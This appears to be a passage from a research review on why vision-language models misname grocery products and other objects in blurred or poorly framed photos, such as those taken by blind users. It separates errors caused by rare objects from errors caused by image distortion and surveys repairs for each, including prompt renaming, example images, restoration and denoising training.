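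Vo and colleagues' method labels a subject "unknown" if the model fails on the original picture, and labels the failure visual if the model fails only after the picture is damaged. But the method can't show which kind of failure is more common, because they made the two groups the same size. The yes-or-no check is also easier than naming a product without suggestions.

### Reading a label and knowing a product

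A model can score well on good photographs without having learned the products, because the product's name is usually printed on the package. It can copy "Select Choice Chewy Chocolate Chip Granola Bars" from a box even if no picture of that brand appeared in its training data. It can't do this with a guide cane, which has no name written on it. The results therefore support only the conclusion that these models can name most American products when the label is legible.

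If part of the label is missing, the model has to rely more on colors, mascots and package shapes. It can connect these with a name only if it has learned what the product looks like, so the number of training examples may begin to matter. GPT-4.1 and Gemini recognized Cheerios with much of the name hidden, but they might have failed on an obscure supermarket's cereal with as much of its name hidden. If so, some of the errors that Garg and colleagues attribute to image quality would also depend on rarity.

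The study offers some evidence that models use whatever text is still visible. In the regression, a large text panel such as a nutrition label lowers GPT-4.1's expected accuracy on fault-free pictures from 97% to 96%. In badly framed pictures it raises expected accuracy from 86% to 89%, perhaps because the small print contains clues when the brand name is out of view.

Models can also recognize a brand without reading anything. In *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported a brand name as visible text on 53–66% of logos that were only symbols. On logos made of words, three of the four models scored at least 96% after mild blur, a 90-degree turn or mirror reversal. Covering parts of the logo with black rectangles lowered all four models' accuracy to 51–59%. The mirror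 result suggests that the models relied on familiar logo shapes as well as letters, which would help more with famous brands than with obscure ones.

Blur did much more harm in Garg and colleagues' photographs, but a correct answer there also had to name the product's variety, which is often in small print, the first text that blur makes illegible.

Garg and colleagues did not count how often any product appeared in training data, though they could have done so for Molmo, whose training data is public. Most of the brands in their study are American, and they expect the models to do worse on products from countries where English is not the main language. One photograph shows a rotated tub of meatballs from Lite n' Easy, an Australian company. None of the four models named the brand, although Gemini read the words "Napoli Meatballs". Either the rotation or the brand's rarity could explain the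 failure, and only a good photograph of the same tub would help show which.

### Wrong answers that name famous brands

Some of the wrong captions named a famous brand instead of a less common one. Gemini and Molmo both identified the Select Choice granola bars as Quaker, which sells well-known bars under the name Chewy. Gemini identified a can of Manwich sauce as Campbell's tomato soup. Molmo identified O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic and Sweet Harvest peaches as Del Monte peas.

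Such errors would be expected from a model that combines the picture with how common each answer is. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{Select Choice}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{Quaker}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{Select Choice})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{Quaker})}\times\frac{P(\text{Select Choice})}{P(\text{Quaker})}.$$

Suppose Quaker is 20 times as common as Select Choice. A clear label might favor Select Choice by 1,000 to 1, which leaves it ahead by 50 to 1 after allowing for Quaker's being more common. If blur or rotation weakens the label evidence to 5 to 1, Quaker comes out ahead by 4 to 1. Guessing Quaker is then reasonable because it would be right four times out of five, but it would be wrong whenever the box is Select Choice.

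But the examples don't all fit this account. Gemini's caption for the granola bars included the words "SELECT CHOICE" from the box, so it had read the brand and still named Quaker. Other errors were misreadings that match no famous brand, such as "Aucinex" for Mucinex, "BIGZIONY" for Bigelow tea and "Dewon" for Dawn juice. Another error replaced one famous brand, Sprite, with another, Pepsi. Garg and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not sort the wrong brands by how common they were, so the share of errors that substitute a more famous brand is unknown.

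The prompt may also have encouraged guessing. It included instructions to name a brand, with Heinz, Coca-Cola and Starbucks as examples, and not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. When Llama mistook Cheerios for baked beans, it described a "plastic container" holding a "prepared meal" from "Heinz". These terms all match or nearly match the prompt's examples, so the error may have come from the prompt rather than from how often Heinz appeared in the training data.

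Models can mistake other brands for famous ones even when the picture is good. *HallusionBench* (2023), a set of trick questions about images, includes the logo of Qiaodan, a Chinese sportswear company. In its tests, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes when asked whether this was the Air Jordan logo, and GPT-4V said that it resembled the Air Jordan logo and linked it to the brand. The logos do look alike, and the question itself suggested the famous name. Still, the example shows that wrongly naming a famous brand is not enough evidence that a poor photograph caused the error.

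### Tests of whether poor images favor expected answers

The most direct test comes from Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*. They used pictures that contradict what a model would expect, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. To measure a model's expectation, they first asked it to complete the statement without a picture and recorded how strongly it preferred "parrot". They then blurred the picture or added noise and checked which answer the model favored. Their equation for the result is

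$$\ln\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{1-P(\text{image wins})}=a\ln\tau-b\pi+c,$$

where $\pi$ is the strength of the expectation and $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture. For blur of width $\sigma$ pixels, $\tau=1/(1+\sigma^2)$.

Both clarity and expectation had a reliable effect in ten of the eleven open models. For LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31, so a blur of 4 pixels divides the odds of the image-based answer by $17^{0.31}$, or about 2.4. That would lower the model's rate of image-based answers from 73% on clean pictures to about 53%. Clarity also mattered in three much newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

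In most of the fits, blur cut the odds by about the same proportion whether the expectation was weak or strong. If brands work the same way, blur would cut the odds of an obscure brand and a well-known one by about the same proportion. The model would still misidentify the obscure brand more easily, because that brand starts with a smaller lead over its rival and a smaller cut is enough to erase it.

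Vankadaru and DuTell also took heavily blurred pictures and restored only the object that contradicted the expected answer. All nine models tested then favored the image-based answer 10 to 35 percentage points more often, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little. This suggests that blur makes the expected answer more likely by obscuring the actual object, and that the quality of the rest of the picture matters less.

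However, clarity and expectation together explain few individual errors, accounting for only 3–10% of the variation in outcomes (measured as deviance on pictures left out of the fit). Expectation also does not directly measure how often an object appeared in training, since a model may expect a parrot because pirates and parrots often appear together in text. The study does not compare brands or other names that differ in frequency.

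In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) likewise found that a simple rule for combining evidence with prior beliefs predicts how models respond as inputs get worse. In their tests, the picture conflicted with accompanying text. Product photographs usually come without such text, so the finding supports the general idea more than its application to brands.

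An older study did use object frequency. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures and recorded which absent objects the models reported. The models more often reported objects that are common in MS-COCO and objects that often appear alongside something in the picture. As the researchers added noise to a picture of a black banana, the model increasingly favored "yellow" and "green" over "black".

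*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes their interpretation. It argues that noise mainly makes models overlook things, which is why they often answer "no" when asked if an object is present. Both accounts may be true of product photographs. A model that overlooks a brand name can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, but when asked to name the brand, it may give a likely one.

The same tendency appears when models read damaged documents. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduces a test using identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, occlusion and low contrast, and finds that models rely too much on the wording they expect. A model may similarly misread a product label by replacing an unreadable variety name with the usual one.

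*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a possible mechanism. As pictures became less like the training data, for example through noise or rotation, image classifiers' outputs moved toward the best guess possible without a picture, which is to give each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. The researchers found that the network's internal features were weaker for unfamiliar pictures, so the output depended more on parts of the network that don't vary with the picture.

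In a dataset dominated by a few labels, this would make answers drift toward the common ones. But some of Kang and colleagues' main examples use CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally common, so the outputs drift toward equal probabilities. They also studied much smaller networks than the VLMs that caption groceries. And a classifier can favor a wrong answer that is no more common than the rest, as when one labels noisy CIFAR-10 pictures as frogs.

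## What repairs each kind of error

If a model misidentifies an object because it saw too few examples, supplying examples or a better-known name for the object should help. If distortion caused the error, restoring the image, taking another one or training the model to handle blur should help. A successful repair can therefore be evidence of what caused an error, but it isn't proof, because the same repair may help with both kinds of error. The evidence is stronger if the repair helps with one kind and not the other.

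### Changing only the name

Parashar and colleagues' repair, REAL-Prompt, changes only the name that CLIP compares with the picture. ChatGPT lists synonyms for each class, and a program puts the one that appears most often in the training captions into the prompt. "Cash machine" becomes "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. The program also discards synonyms that CLIP's text encoder places closer to another class, such as "big cat" for "tiger", because ImageNet also has a class called "tabby cat". Without this filter, accuracy on ImageNet was 50.5% instead of 63.6%.

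REAL-Prompt raised the average accuracy of a small LAION-400M model on eight tests to 66.0%, from 62.6% with OpenAI's hand-written prompts. The gain was 8.6 points on flowers but only 0.7 on ImageNet. The pictures and their embeddings did not change, so the new names must have caused the improvement. For the pictures that CLIP now got right, the image encoder had already captured enough of the object's appearance, and the earlier error came from the embedding of the old name.

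However, a name can work badly in a prompt without being rare. When Parashar and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for a "thorn apple", a plant with white trumpet-shaped flowers, it drew an apple with thorns. It drew the plant correctly when they used the synonym "datura". Both words in "thorn apple" are common, so the name may have failed because it is misleading.

If rare names were the main problem, rare classes should gain the most. Averaged over eight of the nine tests, the rarest fifth of the classes gained 2.6 points and the rest gained 2.5. Including the ninth test, EuroSAT, changes those averages to 4.4 and 2.1. EuroSAT has only ten classes of satellite pictures, and the rarest two gained 18 points. The repair also needs a common synonym, so it could do little for guide canes, which captions rarely mention under any name.

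### Adding example pictures

REAL-Linear, the same group's other repair, adds pictures. For each class, a program finds training captions that contain any of the synonyms, ranks them by how well they match the class, and keeps up to 500 of the images. The researchers train a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of these images and of the class names. They then add its weights, $W$, to those of the REAL-Prompt classifier, $W_{\text{zs}}$:

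$$\bar W=W+W_{\text{zs}}.$$

CLIP does not change, and training the classifier for ImageNet takes about two minutes. Average accuracy on the eight tests rose to 67.8%, 1.8 points above REAL-Prompt. The method takes its images from CLIP's own training data but gives rare classes a larger share of the examples, much as Liang and colleagues did by drawing fewer samples from the largest clusters.

The next table shows how the gains over OpenAI's prompts divide between rare and common classes. The figures are averages of the results from eight tests, excluding EuroSAT.

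| CLIP's training data | Gain on the rarest fifth of classes (points) | Gain on the other classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| LAION-2B | 8.1 | 6.0 |

With LAION-400M, the repair widened the gap between common and rare classes. This is probably because the dataset had fewer than 500 good pictures each for many rare classes, so the "balanced" set was still unbalanced. LAION-2B is much larger, and with it the rare classes gained more than the common ones. On aircraft, the rarest models gained 1.6 points with LAION-400M and 14 with LAION-2B. This fits the rare-object explanation, although the model trained on LAION-2B may also have started with better features.

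### Five photographs of each object

Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP a few example images of each object in ORBIT, the collection of videos filmed by blind people. They averaged the image embeddings of five examples to get a prototype for each object $k$,

$$c_k=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}f_{\text{im}}(x_{k,i}),$$

and CLIP chose the object whose prototype was closest to the test picture. This method does not use the text encoder, so a rare or misspelled name can do no harm. The table shows average accuracy for the 25 CLIP models, in percent.

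| Frames | Objects | Names only | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Disability | 41.8 | 86.2 |
| Clean | Ordinary | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Cluttered | Disability | 25.8 | 54.5 |
| Cluttered | Ordinary | 50.9 | 69.1 |

With five examples instead of names only, the accuracy gap between disability and ordinary objects fell from 17.1 points to 2.1 in clean frames, but only from 25.1 to 14.6 in cluttered ones. Part of the improvement in clean frames could be a ceiling effect, since two scores near 90% leave little room for a gap. But the odds of a right answer in clean frames also became more similar, going from twice as high for ordinary objects as for disability objects to 1.2 times as high.

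When a disability object is alone in the picture, then, CLIP's image encoder can tell it from other objects nearly as well as it can an ordinary one. However, ordinary objects also gained 29 points in clean frames, even though captions mention most of them often. The examples show the same object that appears in the test, such as a particular mug, so CLIP only has to match that mug, not know what mugs look like in general. The additional 15 points that disability objects gained are better evidence about rarity.

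The remaining gap in cluttered frames was still 14 to 15 points with 40 examples per object, so a shortage of examples does not explain it. Names are also an unlikely cause. When descriptions written by GPT-4 replaced names, the gap in cluttered frames was 15.2 points, close to the 14.6 points with example images, even though accuracy was far lower with descriptions.

Two explanations seem plausible. CLIP sums up the whole picture in one embedding, so a mug next to a guide cane affects the result, and the thin cane fills little of the frame. Alternatively, the encoder's features for rare objects may be too weak to work when other things are in view. Cropping the cluttered frames to the object would help show how much the surroundings matter. With examples, the gap was 9 to 10 times as large for models trained on fewer than 100 million pairs as for models trained on more than a billion. Five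 pictures therefore help only if the encoder has already learned a lot, and they cannot fully replace training on rare objects.

Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, devised a similar repair for conversational models. In one of their examples, LLaVA calls a clearly visible bollard a traffic light. Their method learns an embedding for each rare class from labeled pictures and from synonyms and descriptions written by a language model. A small added network uses these embeddings to adjust the visual features that reach the language model, which stays unchanged. The embeddings also serve as a detector, whose best guesses go into the prompt as hints. They report substantial gains on two tests. But a hint containing the word "bollard" can correct the answer even if the model still cannot recognize one, so gains from the hints are weaker evidence about the cause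 of the error than gains from the adjusted features.

### Restoring the picture

The most direct repair for distorted images is to run restoration software on them before the model answers. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in a picture.

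| Model | Original | Motion blur | Motion blur, restored | Out of focus | Out of focus, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 55.1 | 59.4 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.9 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 54.2 | 53.9 |

Restoration software recovered between half and two thirds of the accuracy lost to motion blur. The software had only the blurred picture to work from, so unless it guessed the missing letters, the picture still contained information that the models had failed to use.

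Restoration did not help with out-of-focus pictures, even though poor focus clearly caused errors. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 24 points. The software may be bad at removing this kind of blur, so a failed repair is weak evidence that a distortion didn't cause the errors. Some of the paper's results on other tests are hard to trust. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0% on ScienceQA's picture questions for every kind of distortion, which looks like a fault in the evaluation.

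*CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several repairs on Bagel, a model that can both answer questions about pictures and generate them. The researchers applied 16 kinds of strong distortion to the pictures in six tests. Their method, also called CLEAR, trains Bagel to generate a cleaner version of a distorted picture internally and use it when answering.

| Repair | Average accuracy under strong distortion (%) |
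|---|---|
| None | 59.6 |
| Training to reason in text, without generating pictures | 59.6 |
| Restoring the picture with separate software | 61.9 |
| Training on distorted pictures | 62.1 |
| CLEAR | 65.0 |

Training in text reasoning did not improve accuracy, which suggests that poor reasoning did not cause these errors. CLEAR gained 5.4 points on distorted images, but also 3.4 points on clean ones. The accuracy lost to distortion fell from 7.3 points to 5.3, so only about 2 points of the gain are specific to distorted images. When Hao and colleagues replaced the generated version with an encoding of the distorted image, accuracy fell to 62.1%, so the generated detail accounts for roughly half of CLEAR's gain.

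An image generator restores a distorted image by filling in missing detail from what it has learned. If it sharpened a blurred box of Select Choice granola bars, it might draw the more familiar Quaker logo. Restoration could therefore work well for famous brands and badly for obscure ones, even when the images are equally blurred.

### Training models to tolerate distortion

Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, make the model more tolerant of distorted images instead. During training, they add no distorted photographs, but they add noise to about 10% of the visual features that enter the language model and hide another 2%. The model must then reconstruct the original features from one of its middle layers, as well as predict text as usual. They remove these steps after training, so the model runs as fast as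 before.

Each model trained with denoising was compared with a version trained the same way but without it. Under the strongest distortions, the denoised versions of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL did better on all 11 tests, whether the pictures had noise, blur, weather effects or digital faults. They also did better on most tests with clean pictures, so the table shows how much accuracy each version lost when the pictures were strongly blurred. GQA consists of questions about the objects in everyday photographs and how they relate.

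| Model and test | Clean, without → with denoising (%) | Blurred, without → with denoising (%) | Loss from blur, without → with denoising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA | 61.9 → 63.5 | 56.4 → 59.7 | 5.5 → 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 46.1 → 46.7 | 24.8 → 26.5 | 21.3 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GQA | 60.2 → 64.6 | 51.1 → 57.9 | 9.1 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 81.8 → 83.7 | 33.9 → 35.9 | 47.9 → 47.8 |

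Denoising reduced the loss by more than a quarter on GQA, so it made the models more tolerant of blur, but it barely changed the loss on TextVQA, probably because strong blur destroys small print. Product photographs are more like TextVQA, since the brand and variety are usually words on a label. Denoising would probably help more with a blurred mug than with a blurred cereal box.

The gains on clean pictures also make the method poor evidence about causes. In LLaVA-1.5, the middle layers' visual features became up to 3.8 points better at separating ImageNet classes in ordinary photographs. A model with better features overall might also make fewer rare-object errors, but Parikh and colleagues did not test rare objects separately.

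A control experiment by Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, shows how easy it is to misjudge a repair. They connected one image encoder to four conversational models through a small trained network, similar to LLaVA's projector. They used another network to try to turn a distorted picture's features back into those of the clean one. With LLaVA-1.5, adding this recovery step changed the GQA score from 58.99 to 58.82. When they also trained the connecting network further on clean and distorted pictures, the score rose to 59.67.

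More than half of that gain of 0.85 points came from additional training itself rather than from practice with distorted pictures. The same amount of further training on clean pictures alone raised the score by 0.53 points, to 59.35. Across the four models and nine tests, further training on clean and distorted pictures improved the result in 33 of 36 cases. Models that had this training did better with the recovery step than without it in only 10 of the 36. The differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues count them regardless of statistical significance.

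### Asking for another photograph

A blind person can also retake the picture. Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues wanted better guidance for this, including advice on lighting beforehand, on the camera's angle while aiming, and on any faults afterwards. Some worried that people with several disabilities would find such guidance harder to follow. Garg and colleagues argue that developers should improve the technology first, so that users are not responsible for taking good photographs.

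Several projects have had models give this advice. In an example from *VIAssist* (2024), the model tells the user to stand directly in front of a sign and hold the lens parallel to it. *Right this way* (2024) tests whether models can identify which way to move the camera. Among its cases where the answer is a direction, 68% are left or right. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) uses a prompt, adapted from the app Be My AI, that lets the model request a new picture from a different angle.

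A second photograph is also a good test of what caused an error, because the object and the model stay the same. But the new picture may show another side of the object, so it can be hard to tell whether better framing or a more informative view fixed the error. Guidance may work less well for rare objects, since a model that has not learned what an object looks like may not detect that part of it is missing.

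### Trying one cause's repair on the other's errors

The strongest test would try both repairs, example pictures and image restoration, on both kinds of error. Example pictures should help models identify rare objects in clear photographs but not common objects in blurred ones, and restoration should help with the blurred photographs but not the clear ones. No published study seems to have run this full test, but a few results come close.

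EuroSAT happens to test whether clear examples help CLIP recognize blurry pictures. Its satellite pictures are blurry, while the few that Parashar and colleagues retrieved from LAION are sharp and detailed. A classifier trained only on the retrieved pictures scored 15.6%, compared with 51.5% for CLIP with ordinary prompts. The clear examples did not help, which is what we would expect if rarity and distortion are separate causes of error. But the researchers found at most one picture for some classes, so a lack of examples could also explain the failure.

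Searching outside sources can help a model identify rare entities, but the search often starts from the same bad photograph. *SnapBench* (2026) examines about 1,000 failed searches by two models, one of them a CLIP model. Severe cropping sometimes removed the object from the image. With mild distortion, the models most often retrieved a similar-looking object of the same type, because the distortion had weakened the details that distinguish the two. For a product, this could mean the right brand but the wrong flavor. A search that starts from a poor image may therefore need a better one before it can supply missing knowledge.

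Vo and colleagues came closest to matching repairs with causes. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal features to predict, before it answers, why it is likely to fail. Depending on the prediction, the system repairs the image, helps the model recognize the subject, rewrites the question or supplies facts. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points, but the gain alone does not show that a mismatched repair would have done worse. If the help with recognition includes the subject's name, it could correct errors whether the object is rare or the image is distorted. Vo and colleagues also warn that their labels record how a model behaved in controlled tests and do not establish what caused each error.
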